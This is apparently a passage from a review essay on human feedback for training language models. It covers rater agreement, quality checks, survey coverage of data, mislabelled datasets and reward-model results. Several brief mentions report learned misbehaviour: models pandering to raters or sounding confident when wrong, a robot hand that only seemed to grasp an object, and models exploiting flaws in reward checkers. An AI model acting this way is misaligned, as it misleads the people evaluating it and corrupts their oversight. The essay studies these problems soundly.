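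The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The source supported every claim in 26 of the 30 Reddit summaries they checked and 29 of the 30 news summaries. Copying is also easy to spot, so a rater who mainly looked for it could work quickly.

The project kept training the reward model on new judgements while the language model trained, which made poor raters hard to spot. By the time anyone identified one, that person's choices might already have shaped the reward model.

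Chaudhari and colleagues credit Stiennon and colleagues with tracing the copying to poor feedback, but Ziegler and colleagues had already described a mismatch between what they wanted and what raters rewarded. Stiennon and colleagues quoted that diagnosis and changed their method by collecting comparisons in large batches, retraining the models between batches, and working much more closely with the raters.

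New raters first did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. During the project, raters could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements in video calls. Before reading the original post and comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss.

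The table compares agreement in the two projects. The 2019 figures are for Reddit posts. Random choices match 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two, so the table also gives kappa.

| | Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Stiennon and colleagues, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | 38% (kappa 0.17) | 77% (kappa 0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (kappa 0.48) | 73% (kappa 0.46) |
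| Two raters | 46% (kappa 0.28) | 72% (kappa 0.44) |

The 2019 paper gives the first figure as 46% in its main text and 38% in its appendix. Either way, raters agreed with researchers far more often in the second project, while researchers agreed with one another about equally often in both. The 77% comes from summaries written by one model, for which the researchers had done the most judging themselves. They estimated 73% across all the training data.

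Better feedback probably isn't the only reason the later models did better. Ziegler and colleagues had also trained a model to imitate human-written summaries before training it on raters' choices. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news, but it was much less accurate. Stiennon and colleagues also started from an imitation-trained model and used much larger models, so the effect of the raters can't be separated from these changes.

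The 2019 raters may also have been less wrong about news summaries than they seemed. Ziegler and colleagues were struck that raters preferred even an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues' carefully trained raters had the same preference, giving the opening sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average and the human-written summaries 5.54.

The researchers examined 20 of the 143 cases in which a rater had scored an article's opening sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary. In 13 of them, the summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were highlights from news websites, often written for people who had already read the headline. The researchers concluded that their raters had judged reasonably. On Reddit posts, however, the new raters scored simple copying poorly,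 so the mismatch remains a good explanation there.

### Crowd raters and experts

Raters can also be compared with people other than researchers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of raters on 209 items, each with a prompt and two answers. The prompts covered subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated in-house raters who had been through several rounds of training, and the other was people hired from the general public. Each group judged whether the first answer was better than the second, worse, or about the same.

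The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the items and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine items. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other didn't, so most disagreements were about whether either answer was better rather than which one. If the groups had been forced to pick a winner, some of these disagreements would have become opposite verdicts by chance. The test doesn't show that the experts were right more often, because the researchers didn't check either group against known correct answers.

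Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 85 items. It gave the same verdict as the experts on 64% and as the outside raters on 44%. The 64% is weak evidence for the drop they report from the 70% that people achieved, because the standard error with 85 items is about 5 points and the team had deliberately favoured items on which the two human groups disagreed.

The experts differed from both the outside raters and GPT-4 on 9% of the items. Together with the other two figures, this implies that the experts and outside raters disagreed on 29% to 38% of the 85 items, and that GPT-4 agreed with the experts on roughly 70% to 76% of those items. This suggests that the training had given the experts a consistent standard, though GPT-4 and the experts may simply have shared some preferences.

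Two groups of crowd raters can also differ a great deal. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues hired 300 people through the research platform Prolific to repeat 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. All were native English speakers with approval ratings of at least 95%. Their choices matched those of the original crowdworkers 59% of the time, slightly less often than the choices of Anthropic's researchers had (63%). Three people judged each pair, and their agreement with one another was low (an alpha of 0.25), so a good record on a platform evidently doesn't guarantee consistent judgements.

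### What raters miss

Casper and colleagues call a problem with human evaluators tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different approach. They acknowledge that this distinction is not sharp.

| Problem | Example or cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative raters | Developers select people who agree with their researchers | Tractable |
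| Harmful biases and opinions | Models learn to pander to raters' views | Tractable |
| Sabotage | A rater always prefers harmful answers when a certain phrase appears | Tractable |
| Simple mistakes | Boredom, hurry or a misconception that many people share | Tractable |
| Missing information | A robot hand learned to place itself between the viewer and an object, so that it only seemed to grasp it | Tractable |
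| Biased choice of examples | The conversations that raters judge differ from real use | Tractable |
| Tasks too hard to judge | Raters overlook security flaws in code | Fundamental |
| Raters who can be misled | A wrong answer sounds confident | Fundamental |
| Trade-off between cost and quality | Judging long conversations well takes time | Fundamental |

The evidence for these entries is uneven. The review describes how a sabotage attack could work but says its feasibility is unknown. The evidence on difficult tasks is stronger. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people judging summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

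Casper and colleagues also cite work showing that models trained by RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and can get higher ratings for it. In the egg example, someone who has never timed an egg may trust answer B because it gives clear steps and a reason for cooling the egg, although the ten minutes it gives is wrong. If many raters do this, training will favour answers that sound confident. Casper and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

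A simpler cause of missed errors, measured in a 2025 study by de Langis and colleagues, is that raters don't read everything. The researchers blurred the prompt and both answers, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The software recorded where the mouse went and how long it stayed. This is less natural than ordinary reading, and some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down, but earlier work had found that it gives results similar to eye tracking.

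Participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The answers averaged 130 and 142 words, and the skipped words were mostly near the end. Raters often seem to have decided before they finished reading, particularly about the answer they liked less. The researchers excluded the longest tenth of the items, so raters might skip more in the long answers that chatbots now often give.

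Participants went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% and to the rejected answer in 25%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters were confirming that their choice was good more than checking the alternative for faults.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly. Agreement was unrelated to how much of the text raters read, but skipping text can still do harm. If three raters all stop before the last paragraph, they may agree perfectly about an answer and all miss the dangerous advice at the end.

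Raters may also hand the work to a chatbot. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this was increasingly common among people paid for knowledge work, citing a study by Veselovsky and colleagues, but they gave no rate. A developer may then pay for human feedback and unknowingly receive AI feedback. Screening raters by their agreement with experts might even favour those who use a chatbot, because in Yan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often than outside raters agreed with GPT-4.

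### What the checks can catch

Developers combine several checks, and each has a blind spot.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Raters judge sample items before they start, and those who match the researchers stay | Raters who become careless later, and mistakes the researchers share |
| Known-answer items | Items with an agreed answer appear among the ordinary ones | Errors on hard items, where no agreed answer exists |
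| Overlap | Several raters judge the same item | Mistakes that most raters make |
| Drift check | The same kind of comparison recurs in successive batches | Standards that were wrong from the start |

Scale AI ran the checks for Ziegler and colleagues' project. A few trusted raters first judged a large set of items, and the items that several of them agreed on became test items with known answers. Software mixed these into the ordinary work, estimated how reliable each freelancer was, and showed more or fewer test items depending on its confidence in that person. Freelancers who did badly were removed. Five people each judged 5% of the items.

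The known-answer items contained summaries from the original, untrained model, and at first raters couldn't tell these items from the ordinary ones. As training changed the model's style, the known-answer items started to look different, so a rater could in principle have been careful only with those.

The form of feedback also affected how easy it was to cheat. In an earlier version of the project, raters gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. When most answers deserved a 7 or an 8, raters could get past the filter with simple strategies such as always typing 7, which would have seemed reasonably accurate.

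Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Labels that raters had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. Similarly, in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, dropping inconsistent raters raised agreement without improving the final system. A noisy label still contains some information, and a reward model can average out random mistakes over many examples.

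On the items that enough people had judged in OpenAI's project, a single rater agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

That increase suggests that many of the raters' disagreements about these summaries were mistakes. If two raters agree 72% of the time because each makes independent mistakes, each is right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. Using the majority vote should then raise agreement with a researcher who is as accurate as a single rater from 72% to about 78%. If the disagreement came entirely from pairs with no better answer, a majority vote would be as arbitrary as a single one, and agreement would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the first case.

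The improvement required three times as many judgements, and the researchers usually collected only one per comparison to cover more summaries. Casper and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental because budgets are always limited.

A model could reduce the cost by screening labels, so that experts check only the doubtful ones. Yan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. If a developer accepted an outside rater's label whenever GPT-4 agreed with it, 44% of the 85 items would not need an expert, and experts would dispute at most about a fifth of the accepted labels. But if a confident tone misleads both people and models, the screening would accept the labels that most need checking.

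De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, to deal with raters skipping text. This adds little work and doesn't depend on whether a rater agrees with anyone else, though a rater could probably use a chatbot to answer the questions.

Raters can also catch the researchers' mistakes. During Ziegler and colleagues' project, a programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon wrote only such text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep, so they noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, like the cord that lets workers at Toyota stop the production line.

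## Do surveys focused on algorithms neglect the data?

Algorithm-focused surveys, which sort research by training method, neglect part of the data. Three from 2024 and 2025 describe the forms of feedback and many ways to train on faulty labels, but contain little about the people who gave the labels or the instructions they followed. Surveys organised around feedback describe its forms more fully, though the newest of these contains almost as little about the people who gave the feedback.

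### Who makes the charge

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, an August 2026 preprint, objects that earlier reviews mainly follow algorithms or the stages of a training pipeline. It argues that because feedback links collection, training and testing, a review that treats these stages separately will miss mismatches between them. For example, a developer might train a model on separate scores for factuality and helpfulness, then test it only by how often an AI judge prefers its answers. That test could miss an improvement in factuality.

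The researchers compare their preprint with five earlier surveys, by Fernandes, Jiang, Liu, Ji, Lai and their respective colleagues. In a table, they use a tick for substantial coverage of data, preference modelling, optimisation or evaluation, and a circle for partial discussion. This is weak evidence of neglect, because they were rating their own survey alongside the others and don't explain how much coverage counts as substantial. One of the five, *Bridging the Gap*, is about human feedback.

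Researchers who write about algorithms make similar complaints. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, criticise reviews of alignment (training models to behave as people want) for not properly introducing the data sets used with DPO. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a separate work with the same title, complain instead that surveys on learning from human feedback mention DPO only briefly.

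### What seven surveys cover

The table compares seven surveys, using the passages that discuss feedback and the people who give it. A dash means those passages don't cover the point, though the survey may cover it elsewhere.

| Survey | Main subject | Forms of feedback | Raters and guidelines | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Alignment methods | About 200 words | — | Quotes InstructGPT's rates |
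| Xiao and colleagues (2024) | DPO | One of seven research questions | — | — |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | DPO | Part of a section on data | Notes that annotators differ | — |
| Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) | RLHF, mainly the reward model | One subsection | Screening and education | Compares ratings with comparisons |
| *Bridging the Gap* (2023) | Human feedback | Main subject | Expertise, demographics, platforms and pay | Lists variance as a drawback of scores |
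| Casper and colleagues (2023) | Problems of RLHF | Weaknesses of ratings and comparisons | Nationality, age, race and pay | Quotes rates of 63% to 77% |
| *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) | Human feedback | Main subject | One sentence on scoring guidelines | Analyses disagreement in HelpSteer3 |

The first survey in the table, *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), shows the neglect most clearly. Its July 2024 version compares 33 methods on 13 properties. Three of the properties concern feedback (whether it is a preference or a yes-or-no mark, whether it covers pairs or lists, and whether it comes from people or AI), but none concerns the raters.

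Wang and colleagues do report agreement rates for InstructGPT's contractors, 72.6% among those who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group. They call these rates notably high, but the equivalent kappas are only about 0.45 and 0.55, which most researchers would call moderate.

A survey's organisation doesn't necessarily determine how well it covers data collection. The 2026 preprint gives definitions, formulas and example data sets for each form of feedback. But it doesn't describe how anyone recruited, trained or paid the raters, although its researchers acknowledge that human labels are costly and that disagreement limits their reliability. Chaudhari and colleagues organised their review around the reward model but still covered how developers screen raters. Lambert's textbook is also mainly about training, but he explains how Anthropic's raters marked their preferences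 and how the researchers used the marks.

Some works have good reason to say little about how feedback is collected. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that runs from basic theory to drone networks, gives two of its 25 chapters to RLHF and reasoning models. A reader who wants to know about raters is unlikely to start there. Leaving out raters matters more in a survey that people will use to choose a training method and the data for it.

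### Repairing the labels during training

Algorithm-focused surveys do not ignore data quality. Liu and colleagues call it critical and discuss three problems: annotators may have different preferences (heterogeneity), some pairs have a much clearer winner than others, and some labels are wrong (noise). They describe several methods for each problem, most of which change the training formula rather than the labels.

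One of these methods, ODPO, deals with pairs whose winners are clearer than others. Ordinary DPO treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. ODPO demands a bigger lead for the clearer winner. In the notation used earlier for DPO, and leaving out the scaling constant, the loss becomes

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − Δ)

where the offset Δ grows with the gap in quality. Suppose training has already given the preferred answer a lead of 1.39. With no offset the loss is 0.22, so little pressure remains. With an offset of 1 it is 0.52, so training keeps widening the lead.

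To set the offset, however, a developer has to know how much better the winning answer was, and a simple choice between two answers doesn't record that. Curri-DPO needs the same information because it trains first on pairs with a large difference in ratings and then on closer ones. Both methods depend on what the raters were asked, which the survey leaves out.

Whether disagreement between raters counts as heterogeneity or noise also depends on how they gave the labels. If raters split three to two, methods for heterogeneity would try to serve both sides, while methods for noise would give the minority's labels less weight. The survey puts these methods under neighbouring headings, but a developer with only one label per pair can't tell which applies.

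Corrections for length raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues describe penalties, length adjustments and sampling methods that counteract DPO's tendency to make answers longer. Whether to use them depends on why raters chose long answers. Length helped an answer win in only one of the two collections that Hou and colleagues studied, so the same penalty would suit at most one of them.

Algorithm-focused surveys do cover one part of data collection, the choice of which pairs to label. In active learning, the model selects the examples it would learn most from. Liu and colleagues describe a method that collects human labels only for answers on which the model is uncertain and uses the model's own predictions as labels for the rest. This saves money, but it probably sends raters the closest comparisons, on which they are most likely to disagree.

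### Which labels came from people?

UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 64,000 preference items, shows how easily human and machine labels get mixed up. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists it among data sets that "provide scalar human ratings", but Liu and colleagues give its source as AI. The preprint also contradicts itself by later citing the UltraFeedback paper as an example of a language model acting as judge and giving numeric scores, so the "human" label is almost certainly a mistake.

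This error would mislead a developer who trained on UltraFeedback because of the preprint's description. The developer would think the model was learning what people like, when it was learning what another model rates highly. The preprint's classification has a separate dimension for the source of feedback, and applying that dimension to UltraFeedback would have caught the mistake.

Other entries are also unreliable:

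- The preprint's researchers cite two papers for a set of edited medical summaries called AVS Edits. One paper's title refers to human edits and the other's to synthetic ones, but the preprint doesn't separate them.
- They credit PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of marked reasoning steps, to a 2025 paper about a different benchmark. They credit IFEval, a test of instruction following, to a paper about code repair.
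- Liu and colleagues give the source of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as AI, although crowdworkers chose between the answers. The column might record who wrote the answers, but then HelpSteer and PRM800K should also count as AI, and the survey lists both as human.
- Wang and colleagues mark 29 of their 33 methods as using human feedback. One of these is SimPO, a variant of DPO. But when Liu and colleagues followed the experimental set-up of the SimPO paper, their preference data came from UltraFeedback.

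Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the SimPO entry. Wang and colleagues seem to have recorded the kind of feedback each method was designed for, and a formula works the same way whoever supplied the labels. Their InstructGPT entry likewise lists the feedback as pairs, although the contractors gave rankings. This is a sensible way to classify formulas, but readers can't rely on it to find out what people did.

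The errors aren't confined to data. Liu and colleagues write that a method called ORPO consistently had the highest average score on two models in their own experiments, but their results show it first on one model and fourth on the other. The mislabelled data sets therefore don't prove that the researchers cared less about data than about algorithms. Some may reflect the difficulty of checking hundreds of references.

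### Reasons for leaving the raters out

A survey can leave some topics to other surveys. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives only a brief overview of alignment methods because comprehensive surveys of them already exist. Likewise, a survey of DPO could leave raters to *Bridging the Gap*. However, the three reviews in the table that say most about raters date from 2023 and early 2024. They predate the release of MultiPref's individual labels, the study that tracked how much of each answer raters read, and the Community Alignment survey. The 2026 preprint could have brought the subject up to date, but all it reports from this newer work about who the raters are is one clause on how rating scales can hide demographic differences.

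Surveyors also can't review what companies don't publish. Lambert acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much human judgement goes into the latest models. This excuse is weaker for public data sets. The HelpSteer2 paper reports how many people rated each answer and how well they agreed. Liu and colleagues give the size, source and structure of 25 data sets and benchmarks, and could have added the number of raters per item where it was published.

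A stronger defence is that developers now need fewer people to label data, and when a model supplies the labels, a survey has no human raters to describe. AI feedback is cheaper and faster than human feedback, and *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes it as "eliminating the need for human annotators". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as an answer to the scarcity of data.

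AI labels have their own quality problems. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) reports that AI labels can cut costs and even improve results, but might be noisier than human labels. Liu and colleagues warn that machine-made preference data often lacks diversity, carries biases and doesn't match human judgement closely enough.

Developers also have to give an AI judge guidelines. In the self-rewarding method, which both DPO surveys describe, a model scores its own answers out of five. Xiao and colleagues list its criteria as relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Accuracy is not on the list, though a judge could count it under usefulness or expertise. Answer B about the egg is relevant, clear and fuller than answer A, so it might score well despite its wrong cooking time. As with human raters, a reader would need to see the judge's instructions to predict the score.

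Automatically checkable rewards are the best reason to pay less attention to raters, because a program does the judging. Developers have relied on these rewards heavily since DeepSeek-R1, and the surveys have followed this change. Wang and colleagues later retitled theirs *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, and its new abstract presents checkable rewards alongside RLHF.

The preprint's researchers accept that such signals usually contain little noise, but point out that the signals exist only where something outside the model can confirm the answer. A program could check the egg's cooking time against a recipe, but not whether the user wanted the tip about the tap. The researchers propose calling training without such a check "reinforcement learning with unverifiable rewards".

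They also cite evidence that a model may exploit flaws in the checker instead of solving the task, and that a higher score may not mean better reasoning. Checkable rewards make human labels less important for mathematics and code, but change much less for advice, style and safety, where developers still need someone's judgement.

### Does better data change the results?

The HelpSteer data sets provide the most direct evidence that careful labelling is worthwhile. According to Liu and colleagues, Anthropic's preference data has about 161,000 training pairs, and the original HelpSteer has about 35,000 items. HelpSteer2 is smaller than either, but at least three people rated each of its answers.

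| Training data for the reward model | Size | How often the reward model picked the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 21,000 rated answers | 88.8% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | About 161,000 pairs | 73.9% |
| Original HelpSteer | About 35,000 rated answers | 66.1% |

The percentages come from the HelpSteer2 researchers' own tests on RewardBench. The fairest comparison is between the two HelpSteer sets, where the smaller set produced a reward model that was right 22.7 percentage points more often. Better answers and more careful rating probably each explain some of this gap. Both are part of the data, so the result supports the argument that surveys should pay attention to the data.

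Experiments in algorithm-focused surveys usually can't show such an effect, because they hold the data fixed. Liu and colleagues applied nine training methods to four starting models. For two models already tuned to follow instructions, they made new preference pairs from the models' own answers. They fine-tuned the other two on chats first, then used UltraFeedback. The table gives average scores on six tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning.

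| Starting model | Before preference training | Lowest of the nine methods | Highest of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 25.4 | 25.2 (RRHF) | 31.6 (ORPO) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 31.9 | 31.7 (RRHF) | 35.1 (SLiC-HF) |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 34.9 | 32.6 (ORPO) | 34.2 (DPO and R-DPO) |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 38.6 | 37.3 (KTO and ORPO) | 38.7 (RRHF) |

ORPO was the best method for one model and the worst, or tied for worst, for two others. On the instruction-tuned models, the nine methods were within 1.6 points of one another, and only one improved on the starting score, by 0.1. These tests don't measure whether people like the answers, so they can't show that preference training was useless. Their scores also can't be compared directly with the RewardBench figures. The results suggest that choosing a method from a survey's ranking is risky, since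 the order of the methods changed with the starting model and the data.

The newer algorithms may make labels more important. Xiao and colleagues explain that a separate reward model can smooth out inconsistent labels before the language model learns from them. DPO has no such step, and they describe it as highly sensitive to noisy data because it fits the given pairs too closely. A study by Im and Li, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that noisier feedback increased the risk that a model would do badly on new data. A developer who switches to DPO to save computing power may therefore have to spend more on labels.

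Cleaning the data after collection doesn't always help, however. Dropping the less reliable raters improved neither Stiennon and colleagues' reward model nor Kreutzer and colleagues' translation system. HelpSteer2 also discarded many labels, but it started with better answers and several raters for each one.
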